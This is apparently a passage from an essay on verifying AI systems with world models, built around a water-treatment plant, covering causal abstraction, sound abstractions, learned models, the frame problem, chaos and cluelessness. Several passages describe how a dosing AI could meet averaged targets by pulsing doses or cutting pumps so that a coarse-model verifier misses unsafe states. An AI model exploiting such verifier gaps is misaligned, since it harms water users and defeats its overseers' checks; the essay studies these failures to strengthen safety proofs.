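We can shrink a causal model by deleting variables or by merging them. The plant's model merges them when it uses a single chlorine level for all the water in the pipes. Researchers who study *causal abstraction* ask whether a detailed model and a coarser one agree on the effects of interventions.

### Why total cholesterol misled researchers

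*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives an example from medicine. Doctors once thought total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease. When researchers tested this with diets that raised or lowered the total, a higher total led to more heart disease in some studies and less in others. The total combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which is harmful, with high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is protective, and a diet can raise the total through either.

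Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that a patient's risk score is LDL minus half of HDL.

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any diet | 120 | 40 | 160 | 100 |
| After a diet that raises LDL | 160 | 40 | 200 | 140 |
| After a diet that raises HDL | 120 | 80 | 200 | 80 |

Both diets raise the total from 160 to 200, but one increases the risk and the other reduces it, so setting the total to 200 has no single effect on risk. A larger trial wouldn't find one, because its result would depend on the mix of diets. A coarse variable is safe to use only if every way of realising a given value has the same effect on the harm, or if the model uses the worst of the possible effects.

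The same problem can arise with chlorine. A test for total chlorine measures free chlorine and chloramine together. In Washington's old pipes, free chlorine preserved the coating that held the lead in place and chloramine broke it down, so the same reading could occur whether the coating lasted or broke down.

### Two routes to one answer

The formal theory uses two maps. The *state map*, τ, turns each detailed state into a coarse one. For example, "LDL 160, HDL 40" becomes "total 200". The *intervention map*, ω, does the same for interventions, so "set LDL to 160 and HDL to 40" becomes "set the total to 200".

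There are then two ways to predict the coarse result of a detailed intervention i. A modeller can carry out i in the detailed model and coarsen the outcome, or coarsen i and carry it out in the coarse model. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if both routes give the same probabilities for every allowed intervention:

τ(P^do(i)) = Q^do(ω(i)),

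where P is the distribution in the detailed model and Q the distribution in the coarse one. Every coarse intervention must also have a detailed counterpart, and ω must preserve order. This means that if someone can carry out one detailed intervention on top of another, the same must hold for their coarse versions. Without that rule, doing nothing in the detailed model could count as an intervention in the coarse one.

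Total cholesterol fails the test because two detailed interventions, with risks of 140 and 80, become the same coarse intervention, and the coarse model can predict only one risk for it. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages pass the test in linear models if every variable in the group has the same total effect. Here, one unit of LDL changes the risk by 1 and one unit of HDL by −0.5. If both effects were 1, total cholesterol would pass.

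They also prove that a model of where a process settles can be an exact transformation of a model of the process over time. At the water plant, if the dose u and the disturbance w never change, the chlorine settles at 2(u + w), which is 1.0 for the usual dose of 0.5 and no disturbance. But this coarse model is exact only for interventions that hold the dose constant. If the AI system instead gives a dose of 2.5 at every fifth step and nothing in between, the average dose is still 0.5, but the chlorine cycles through 2.58, 1.29, 0.65, 0.32 and 0.16, and the last of these is below the safe floor of 0.2. A verifier that used the coarse model and checked only the average dose would miss the unsafe level. Exactness depends on the set of allowed interventions, and an AI system may act in ways that the modellers didn't include.

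### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation is far too permissive. It allows a model of the water plant and a model of a football league to be exact transformations of each other. Suppose the only allowed intervention in each model is to do nothing, and the background conditions are certain, so each model has exactly one outcome. If the state map sends every state of the plant to the league's one outcome, the plant's mapped outcome matches the league's, as exact transformation requires. A map from the league to the plant works the same way. Beckers and Halpern therefore add requirements step by step.

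| Definition | Added requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | The routes agree for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background conditions | Unrelated models that match only because hardly anything can happen in them |
| τ-abstraction | The state map determines which interventions correspond, and every coarse state has a detailed state behind it | Convenient pairings of different interventions, and coarse models with extra possibilities |
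| Strong abstraction | The coarse model allows every intervention on its own variables | Coarse variables that nobody can set separately |
| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable summarises its own group of detailed variables | Coarse variables that share ingredients |

Their example of a legitimate merger is an election with 99 voters in three groups, where members of a group respond to advertisements with the same probabilities. A campaign can replace the 99 votes with three group totals and still predict the effect of each advertisement. But if someone bribes a single voter, the coarse model has no matching intervention.

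*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) argues that the criticism of exact transformations doesn't apply in a framework that imposes consistency independently of probabilities. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats many published definitions as special cases of a single one, which suggests that the dispute is mostly about how much a definition should require.

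### Testing the variables left over

A constructive abstraction puts any detailed variable with no coarse counterpart into a leftover group. For the plant's model, that group would include the leaves and the age of the pipes. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) argue that saying such variables have no causal influence is "a strong empirical claim" that researchers must test.

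One benchmark compares more than thirty measures of whether a coarse description is valid. It uses ten systems with known coarse descriptions, including a gas made of particles and a microprocessor simulated transistor by transistor, and some of the descriptions contain deliberate errors. In six controlled experiments, only two measures caught every error. Both also overwrite the leftover variables with random values and check whether the coarse outcome changes. In one experiment, a leftover variable affected the result, and measures that never disturbed the leftover variables consistently missed this.

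Engineers with a detailed simulation of the plant could use this method to find out whether leaves matter, but they could only overwrite variables that the simulation contains. Rare errors also take many interventions to find. About 30 were enough for most of the systems, but the number needed is inversely proportional to how often the error occurs. For an error that affects one intervention in a million, engineers would need about three million random interventions to have a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once.

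### When the two routes nearly agree

Few coarse models match a finer model exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a climate model that merges wind speeds across the equatorial Pacific into one coarse variable and sea temperatures into another. One state of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, but the coarse model's predictions are only approximately right.

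They measure the error as the largest distance between the results of the two routes, across every allowed intervention and every set of background conditions. They also need a map from detailed background conditions to coarse ones, and they choose the map that makes this largest distance as small as possible. If the resulting distance is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α. An error of zero gives the exact τ-abstraction.

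Suppose HDL always lies between 40 and 80. The risk equals the total minus 1.5 times HDL, so it lies between the total minus 120 and the total minus 60. The best single prediction is the total minus 90, and α is 30. At a total of 200, the model predicts a risk of 110, but the true risk may be anywhere from 80 to 140. A doctor who must keep the risk below 150 can still use this model if she adds 30 to every prediction, which means keeping the total below 210.

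Beckers and colleagues also define less strict measures. One averages the error over background conditions, another takes the probability of a large error, and a third also averages over the ways of carrying out a coarse intervention. They justify the third with the example of setting a room to 70°F. A heater could produce that average by making one corner very hot and leaving the rest freezing, but people don't expect this, and it is unlikely because heaters often have fans.

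That reasoning is much weaker for an AI system that searches for the cheapest way to hit a target. Suppose it can save money by running fewer pumps, so that the half of the town near the plant gets chlorine at 2.0 and the other half gets none. The average is still 1.0, as the operators wanted. The operators may never have reached that average this way, but the AI system could do so every day. The worst-case measure includes this case, whereas an average based on the operators' habits would give it almost no weight.

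Each of these measures also depends on how the modeller defines distance between coarse states. Beckers and colleagues leave that choice to the application, and note that researchers may give zero weight to a variable that doesn't interest them. Leaving lead out of a model has the same effect as giving it zero weight, so the model's error can be zero however much lead is in the water.

### Safety needs only one direction

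An exact abstraction includes everything the detailed system can do and nothing else. An overapproximation may include more, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow the same in their definition of a *sound abstraction*. Let f be the dynamics of the detailed system, which take each state to a probability distribution over the next. Let a be the relation that links detailed states to coarse ones, and g the dynamics of the coarse model. The condition is

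f ⨟ a ⪯ a ⨟ g,

where ⨟ means "followed by". On the left, the system takes a real step and the modeller coarsens the result. On the right, the modeller coarsens first and the coarse model takes the step. The sign ⪯ means, roughly, that the right side has to allow everything on the left but may allow more. Exactness would require an equals sign.

A case without probabilities shows most simply why this is enough. Suppose the modeller marks a coarse state as unsafe whenever any detailed state it represents is unsafe. If the real system could get from its starting point to an unsafe state, each step on the way would have a counterpart in the coarse model, so the coarse model could reach an unsafe state too. A proof that the coarse model never reaches an unsafe state therefore also shows that the real system never does.

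A sound coarse model of cholesterol can assign a total of 200 a risk between 80 and 140, as long as HDL stays between 40 and 80. The doctor can prove from this range that the risk is below 150, but not that it is below 100, even for a patient whose risk is actually 80. Since she only needs an upper limit, she could keep just the worst value, 140. Bounding the risk this way is less demanding than Savage's condition for a microcosm, which requires averages to match exactly.

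The one-sided condition doesn't support every kind of proof. If engineers use a sound model to show that some dose *can* restore the chlorine after a storm, the recovery could be one of the model's extra behaviours, which the real plant lacks.

At the plant, the map takes the full state of the river, the pipes and the town to a chlorine level. The leaf storm makes this abstraction unsound because it lowers the chlorine more in one step than the coarse model allows. The engineers could restore soundness by widening the disturbance to 0.6, but the safety proof would then fail.

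Lead has no noticeable effect on chlorine, so it doesn't violate the condition on the dynamics, but it causes trouble with the rule for marking states. A chlorine level of 1.0 stands for both towns with clean water and towns with lead in the water, so the rule marks it unsafe, along with every other level. An engineer who followed the rule would discover that a model of chlorine alone is too coarse to prove anything about lead poisoning, but only if she had counted lead poisoning as a harm in the detailed model.

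### Maps that make anything fit

Researchers also use causal abstraction to study neural networks. They propose an algorithm that a network might use and look for a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. Then they run the network on one input, replace some of its internal values with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

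Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm is an abstraction of any neural network if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that each layer of the network preserves all the information about its input. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated map can then use that information to perform the algorithm's computation.

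Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in experiments. In one task, a language model reads that Ann and Ben went to a shop and that Ben gave a drink to someone, and should name Ann as the recipient. Untrained models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100 percent of tests once the map was flexible enough. They caution that their theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem, but assumes that networks store information linearly. The researchers see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

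The plant's chlorine model is fairly safe from this trick because the number in the model is supposed to match the sensor reading, which largely fixes the map. A learned world model, however, may have internal variables that correspond to no instrument. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where the detailed model represents each coarse variable. Engineers could therefore have an accurate learned model without knowing which part of it represents chlorine, which they would need to know to write the safety specification.

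### Learned models with measured errors

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, along with an estimate of how far each model departs from the real environment. This builds on work from 2022 and 2023 in which Delgrange and others learned simplified models with measurable abstraction error. A common measure of this error is a *bisimulation metric*, which bounds how much two descriptions differ in their rewards and in the probabilities of what happens next.

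If a bound of this kind guaranteed that a learned model's prediction of the plant's next chlorine level was never off by more than 0.05, the engineers could widen the disturbance from 0.3 to 0.35. The chlorine would then stay between 0.3 and 1.7, so the model would be sound and the plant would still pass.

Existing estimates are usually weaker than that. Delgrange writes that they are conservative and often assume either that the data always come from the same distribution or that the agent has explored every state. An average error of 0.05 on past data could come from 19 perfect predictions and one with an error of 1.0. Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that trained in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data didn't include the forklifts that use it.

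Delgrange suggests that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified and update the error estimates as the robot gathers data. This seems a sensible precaution, and it works even if nobody thought of forklifts, because the model represents location and the verifier can tell that the shortcut is new. If forklifts began using the main corridor after training, the verifier would still treat that route as familiar, and the robot would have no warning until it encountered one.

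### Who supplies the detailed model?

All these methods compare a coarse model with either a more detailed model or data from the real system. The theorems always use a more detailed model, which somebody has to provide. Rubenstein and colleagues write that there is no such thing as a "correct" model and that "it's turtles all the way down". They prove that exact transformations can be chained, so if a chlorine model agrees with a chemical model and the chemical model agrees with a molecular one, the chlorine model agrees with the molecular one too. But the chain doesn't test the molecular model. Even LDL and HDL each cover many different particles, which may not all have the same effect on the heart.

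Physics is the best candidate for the most detailed model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are probably completely accurate in some domains, since effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. They would have the specification require the system to stay within those domains. They regard the computing power this approach needs as one of the main obstacles.

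Even with unlimited computing power, the engineers would have to decide which states of the world to consider. The laws of physics determine how a town changes from one moment to the next, but not what is in its river or pipes. If the soundness condition had to hold for every physically possible state, the coarse model would have to allow for a river full of acid, and no dose would pass. So the engineers must limit the proof to states they consider realistic. The proof covers leaf storms only if those states include a river full of leaves.

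## Can anyone say in advance what will be relevant?

To decide which states of a town are realistic, engineers have to judge in advance what could matter. Some philosophers of mind doubt that anyone could make such judgements by a general method. Their argument grew out of a technical puzzle in artificial intelligence called the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

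### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes wanted programs to reason about actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates a difficulty with this, using an object that somebody paints blue and then moves to the garden. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. The program can prove that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because it can't rule out from these rules that moving the object changed its colour.

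A programmer could write a rule for every property that an action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000 rules. Researchers preferred a single default, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it changed. Classical logic can't express this default, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. If we conclude that an object kept its colour when somebody moved it, and then learn that they moved it into a pot of paint, we should withdraw that conclusion.

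Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion. Early versions failed on simple stories. In the "Yale shooting problem", someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The default assumption that things stay as they are should imply that the gun stays loaded and the man dies. But it equally allows a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives, because each story has one exception to the default. Later logics dealt with such cases, and the encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

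At the water plant, the equation for the next chlorine level contains only the current level, the dose and the disturbance, so it implies that nothing else affects the chlorine. Like the closed-world assumption, the equation is a concise way to make this claim but gives no reason to believe it.

### When to stop thinking

*Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that shows the wider difficulty of saying in advance what will be relevant. A robot has to fetch an object from a room, where the object is on a wagon with a time bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. The second tries to work out every consequence before acting, and has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. The designers program a third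 robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but the bomb explodes while it is still listing thousands of things to ignore.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Engineers who tried to justify a model boundary one variable at a time would have the same problem as the third robot.

Relevance also depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now hold tea, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is clear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here. A robot needs to recognise its context to know which features matter, but it can recognise the context only from features it has already judged relevant, which requires a broader context. Engineers face a similar regress when they need a larger model to decide what a smaller one may omit.

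Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) calls the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the original puzzle. Chow, extending an analysis by Samuels, treats the frame problem as a set of related problems. A safety proof can use the accepted solution to the logical puzzle and still need an answer to the wider problem.

### Why botany might matter to astronomy

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor compared how people form beliefs with how scientists confirm theories, and argued that both have two troublesome properties.

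The first is *isotropy*, which means that any fact may bear on any belief. Fodor thought that botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if someone found a connection. Researchers have since found one in tree rings. Rings from the years 774 and 775 contain a jump in radioactive carbon, which many take as evidence of an extreme solar storm.

Fodor called the second property *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. How well the evidence supports a belief depends on features of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity.

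The *Duhem–Quine thesis*, named after Quine and the physicist Pierre Duhem, underlies both properties. A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or an assumption is wrong, but not which. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity, attributed the deviation to an unknown planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers predicted another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong.

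If a sensor at the water plant reads 0.4 when the model allows nothing below 0.7, the cause could be leaves, a faulty sensor, a blocked pump or a wrong figure for how much chlorine survives each step. A monitor can therefore detect that the model has failed without identifying the missing variable.

### From "may matter" to "can't be left out"

Fodor was writing about minds, but his premises also yield an argument against any model boundary:

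1. Engineers may leave a variable out only if they are justified in believing that it is irrelevant to the specification.
2. This belief is about how the world works, so it needs evidence.
3. By isotropy, the evidence may come from any field, including fields the engineers haven't consulted.
4. By the Quinean property, the strength of the evidence depends on everything else they believe, so a discovery about something remote may weaken it.
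5. Therefore, any outside variable may turn out to be relevant.
6. Therefore, engineers are never justified in leaving a variable out.

Step 5 is plausible if "may" only means that the engineers' evidence doesn't completely rule it out. Isotropy is about evidence, not causes, so step 5 doesn't mean that everything affects the chlorine. For example, customers' complaints about taste are evidence about the chlorine but don't change it. Whether tiny physical causes can have large effects is a separate question.

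The move from step 5 to step 6 is the doubtful one. Even the colour of the pump house might matter, since a dark roof could warm a water tank and chlorine decays faster in warm water. But an engineer who has estimated this effect and found it tiny is justified in ignoring the colour, even though some future discovery could prove her wrong. Step 6 follows only if justification requires ruling out every such discovery. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* (Deise, 2008) argues that Fodor relies on a standard of rationality that nobody can meet, and that we should replace it with one that people could meet at least in principle.

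So the argument works against certainty but not against ordinary justified belief. A safety guarantee requires more than ordinary justified belief about each exclusion, but less than certainty. The engineers need a limit on the chance that a wrong exclusion leads to harm.

### Weighing effect against effort

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor’s Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, deny that rational people consider all the relevant evidence. Someone who cooks osso bucco for Granny may remember that she likes Italian food and forget that she once said good veal was hard to find, without being irrational. They define information as more relevant the more it changes a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. On their account, several lines of thought compete for attention at any moment, and the mind pursues the one with the greatest expected relevance.

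This gives Hamlet a reason to stop thinking. But Sperber and Wilson admit that they haven't solved Fodor's problem and that the strategy would cut short some lines of thought "with great hidden potential".

Engineers could adapt it by counting harm instead of changes in belief. Suppose another month of searching for missing variables would cost £50,000 and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a £10 million disaster. The expected saving is £10,000, so they should stop. This is a sensible way to spend money, but stopping doesn't reduce the chance of disaster. To get the 1 in 1,000 figure, they also have to estimate how likely they are to find something they haven't thought of.

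### Rough methods that usually work

In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers objects to Fodor's comparison with science. Science is public, relies on written records and can take centuries to change its conclusions, while a person often has to decide in seconds. He thinks rough methods are enough for such quick decisions. Someone who hears that buffaloes are dangerous can search her memory for beliefs about buffaloes and about harmless things, and see whether any conflict with the claim. Carruthers calls this a "fair approximation" to checking every belief.

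Carruthers may be right about individual minds, but drawing a model boundary is much more like doing science. Teams do it over months, using written records and other people's published results, so his objection does little to help engineers answer Fodor.

A memory search of this kind can also fail when the missing fact is a connection between two subjects. Before Washington changed its disinfectant, a search under "lead" would have turned up the dangers of lead, and a search under "chloramine" would have turned up its advantages as a disinfectant. Hardly anyone knew that chloramine could break down the coating inside old pipes. A search under "changing treatment" might have turned up the EPA's general warning from 1999.

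Fodor objected that proposals like this still require somebody to decide where the search stops, which was the original question. Trial and error can probably settle it for everyday purposes, because people who stop too early make mistakes and learn from them. But engineers would have to go through rare disasters to learn about them this way.

Even if engineers are rarely wrong about any single variable, they are likely to make at least one mistake when they judge enough of them. Suppose they are right 99.9 percent of the time when they judge a variable irrelevant, and that their errors are independent. If they leave out 2,000 variables, the chance that they are right about all of them is 0.999^2000, or about 14 percent.

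The figure of 2,000 is also arbitrary, because nobody can count the variables in the world. Fodor made a related point by calling every particle a *fridgeon* whenever his fridge is on, so that switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Sperber and Wilson answer that nothing further follows from being a fridgeon, so the concept isn't worth having. That is a good reason to leave fridgeons out of a world model. But engineers can invent as many harmless variables as they like, so the number of harmless ones is no evidence that the next will be harmless too.

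### Many specialists at once

Shanahan and Baars accept that a thought may need information from any field, but deny that this requires an impossibly large search. In a well-organised store, a computer can find one item among a billion in about 30 steps. They also think Dennett's story is misleading because it depicts a single process that considers one possibility after another.

They propose that many specialist processes work in parallel and compete to broadcast their results to all the others, an arrangement called a *global workspace*. When someone sees an elephant in an inkblot, a process that detects elephant shapes has responded to the blot, without a central process checking for a face, then a butterfly, then an elephant.

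A safety review could work in much the same way. When a water company proposes a new treatment, a chemist, a microbiologist and a plumber can each look for trouble in their own field, and nobody has to go through a list of everything.

Shanahan and Baars make a good case that Fodor never showed such thinking to be infeasible. But their theory is about how a mind finds information it already has. If no specialist detects elephants, the elephant goes unnoticed, and nothing alerts the others to the gap. The same would happen in a safety review if nobody knew about pipe coatings. Shanahan and Baars also set aside the consequences of a person's beliefs that she has never worked out, because they think how far she can follow such consequences is a separate question from how she selects relevant information. That is reasonable in a theory of human thought, but in a safety proof, a missed consequence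 of this kind could kill someone.

### Building a place where little is relevant

Critics of early AI, such as Dreyfus, complained that its successes came from chess and from artificial "microworlds", where the designers knew in advance every fact that could be relevant. This is a serious objection to a theory of human intelligence, because people cope with situations that nobody has prepared for them. Engineers don't need such a theory, and they can build a microworld on purpose. Giving the plant a single chlorine inlet is a small step toward doing so.

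The water company could go further by holding treated water in a sealed tank and releasing it only if a sensor shows enough chlorine. Leaves in the river could then delay a release, but no upstream disturbance, even one nobody had thought of, could make the plant send out water with too little chlorine. The proof would depend on a tank, a valve and a sensor, which engineers can inspect and test, so this approach can support a guarantee that better guesses about the river can't.

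Events outside the tank can still affect it, though. A bird might get in through a damaged hatch, or a power cut might leave the valve open. Engineers can search for such failures more thoroughly than they can search a whole river basin, but they can't prove that they have found them all. The tank also doesn't protect the water from lead pipes further along. And many useful jobs for AI, such as advising patients, can't be done in a sealed environment.

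### Do language models answer Fodor?

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests language models on the frame problem by restating it as a prompt in ordinary language. Today's models also do long tasks, such as repairing large programs, without anyone first listing the relevant facts. They combine information from almost any field, which is strong evidence against Fodor's view that no known kind of computation could do so.

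A defender of Fodor could answer that he was attacking the theory that thinking consists of inferences over sentence-like representations, and that neural networks may work differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers argue that the frame problem arises for networks too. Even if it does, today's models often cope with it well.

It is hard to measure how well AI models would cope with a variable that nobody has thought of. Examiners have to know which facts were relevant before they can mark an answer, so a test mostly shows whether a model can find what somebody already knew. If engineers ask a current model about switching to chloramine, it will very probably mention lead, because people have written so much about the lead in Washington's water after its switch. A harder test would use a model trained only on text from before that switch.

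Suppose researchers gave such a model 300 past changes in water treatment and it identified every variable that later caused harm. A model that misses something in 1 percent of cases would have only about a 5 percent chance of missing nothing in all 300, so the researchers could be fairly confident that its error rate was below 1 percent for similar changes. To be as confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases, and there may not be that many on record. A new kind of treatment might also differ from all the past cases.

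Even a very good record would be evidence that the model has good judgement, but not proof that its latest judgement is correct. The water company wanted a verifier so that nobody would have to trust the AI system that sets the doses. If a second AI system decides what the world model can leave out, the company has to trust that one instead, and the verifier can't check its decision.

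## Do small outputs have bounded effects in the long run?

Engineers often leave an influence out of a model because it is small, as they might with the colour of the pump house. They could ignore most of what an AI system does outside its model for the same reason, including the heat from its pumps and the traffic behind the lorry that delivers its chlorine, but this reasoning works only if small effects stay small.

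Small outputs have bounded long-run effects in the chlorine model, but small differences in the weather grow. Suppose two plants in the model get the same doses and disturbances, but one starts with 0.1 more chlorine. The difference halves each step, so after ten steps it is about 0.0001.

### How small differences grow

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied three equations for a fluid heated from below. The equations contain no randomness and their solutions stay within fixed limits, but almost none of the solutions ever repeat. Lorenz found that two starting states too similar to tell apart can develop into very different states.

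He illustrated this with a simpler rule for a number M between 0 and 1. The next value is 2M if M is below 1/2, and 2 − 2M if M is above 1/2. Each step doubles any small difference between two starting values. A difference of one millionth grows to about the size of the whole range in 20 steps, since 2^20 is roughly a million.

More generally, a small difference ε changes on average like ε·e^(λt), where t is time and λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. The difference grows if λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. For Lorenz's rule λ is 0.69 per step, and for the chlorine model it is −0.69. Roughly, a system is *chaotic* if it stays within limits but has a positive Lyapunov exponent.

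Suppose the error in a weather forecast starts at a millionth the size of a full weather pattern and doubles every 1.5 days. It reaches full size after about 20 doublings, or 30 days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate would add ten doublings, or 15 days. With a constant doubling time, forecasters could predict as far ahead as they liked if they measured accurately enough.

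In 1969 Lorenz proposed that the real limit is stricter. The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why with a forecasting model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and is accurate for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller eddies, but suppose errors in those eddies grow twice as fast. The improvement then adds only 3.5 days, the next halving adds 1.75, and the total never exceeds

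7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 14 days.

Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the theory is widely accepted, but that the two-dimensional equations Lorenz used to support it are less widely accepted. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* suggests that forecasts beyond two weeks may be possible.

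A learned world model can miss this kind of growth. Palmer describes a 2023 test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig reduced the initial errors in several weather models to a thousandth of their usual size. The small-scale errors grew quickly in the physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in an AI model. A verifier that relied on such a model could wrongly conclude that a small output has a small effect.

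### Which storms, and how many

In the talk *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He left the question open, but pointed out that if a flap of its wings can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that over the years tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur. At most, they change the order in which tornadoes occur.

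His rule for M behaves this way. From almost any starting value, M spends 10 percent of its time between 0.6 and 0.7. Changing the starting value by a millionth produces a completely different sequence after 20 steps, but M still spends 10 percent of its time in that interval.

Now suppose the water plant's town floods in 2 percent of years. The heat from the pumps disturbs the air slightly, and a year later the weather is unrelated to what it would have been without the plant. The chance each year that the plant causes a flood that would not otherwise have happened is 0.02 × 0.98, or 1.96 percent, and the chance that it prevents one is the same. So the plant causes a flood about once in 51 years and prevents one equally often, and the town still floods in 2 percent of years.

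### Cluelessness

Ethics has a similar problem with the remote consequences of ordinary actions. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used it against *consequentialism*, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarize his argument that many actions affect, directly or indirectly, which people come to exist. These actions probably have enormous consequences that nobody can trace, so the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that consequentialism can't guide us.

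Even a chlorine delivery can affect who is born, because a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, estimate that an action has probably altered a conception once it has changed the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives. If a weekly delivery slightly delays 1,000 people, the total reaches 700,000 in about 13 years. The resulting child then affects other people, for example by causing or avoiding road accidents.

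In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that such effects don't fade like ripples on a pond, because a changed birth leads to more changed births. She also argues that they won't cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 remote effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm. The average total is zero, but the actual total is typically about 80 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. So we can't know which of two actions will turn out better.

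Greaves argues that we can still know which day is better in expectation. For any story in which sending the lorry on Monday leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which sending it on Tuesday does. If we give both stories the same probability, they cancel out when we compare the two days' expected values.

This reasoning uses the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle contradicts itself when applied without restriction. If we know nothing about a book's colour, the principle gives "red" a probability of 1/2 when the options are red and not red, but 1/10 when we list ten colours. Lenman rejects the principle for this reason. Greaves thinks some restricted version must be right, because medicine and everyday reasoning depend on one. She also thinks this version covers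 stories that mirror each other exactly.

She calls these *simple* cases. In *complex* cases, there are reasons to think each option would have better remote consequences than the other, and it is unclear how to weigh those reasons. For example, bed nets save children from malaria, which may increase the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, but they aren't symmetric, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

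The Monday and Tuesday deliveries are a simple case. Washington's change of disinfectant was a complex one, because changing water chemistry can reduce one harm and increase another through different mechanisms. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. *Clues for consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) is more optimistic. It argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we can't foresee most of those consequences.

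### An argument for doing nothing

Many people who reject consequentialism think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and that benefits to some people don't easily make up for harm to others. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that these beliefs, combined with the remote effects of ordinary actions, imply that we should do as little as possible.

In one thought experiment, rolling a pair of magic dice earns you a dollar and either saves a stranger's life or kills a stranger, with no reason to expect either result more. Most people who hold these beliefs would refuse to roll. But driving to the supermarket is similar because it changes who is born, which causes some fatal accidents and prevents others.

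Suppose we score causing a death as −2, saving a life as +1, allowing a death as −1 and allowing someone to be saved as +1. If death and rescue are equally likely, acting scores an average of −0.5 and staying at home scores 0. With a thousand such effects, the expected score for acting falls to −500, which easily outweighs the benefit of getting the groceries.

MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to question the beliefs that lead to it. They think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a demanding duty to improve the distant future. They also consider chaos theory a distraction, because linear systems can be sensitive to their starting conditions too, and chaotic systems often keep a stable overall pattern.

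### Causing harm and raising its probability

A safety specification such as "the AI system never causes anyone to be harmed" can run into the same difficulty. At the water plant, the chance of causing at least one extra flood in a century is 1 − 0.9804^100, or about 86 percent. With an accurate enough world model, the verifier would reject every dosing schedule. With a cruder model, it might accept some schedules, but only because the model left out the weather. A shorter horizon would reduce the chance of a flood caused by the plant, but the specification would still forbid any remote harm within that time.

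Another kind of specification limits how much the system raises the probability of a harm:

P(harm | do(system runs)) − P(harm | do(nothing)) ≤ p.

Ammann gives a bound of this form, relative to doing nothing, as an example of what the British programme wants its tools to express. In the flood example, both probabilities are 2 percent, so the plant passes even if p is zero. The specification allows the plant to change which years have floods, as long as it doesn't make floods more likely.

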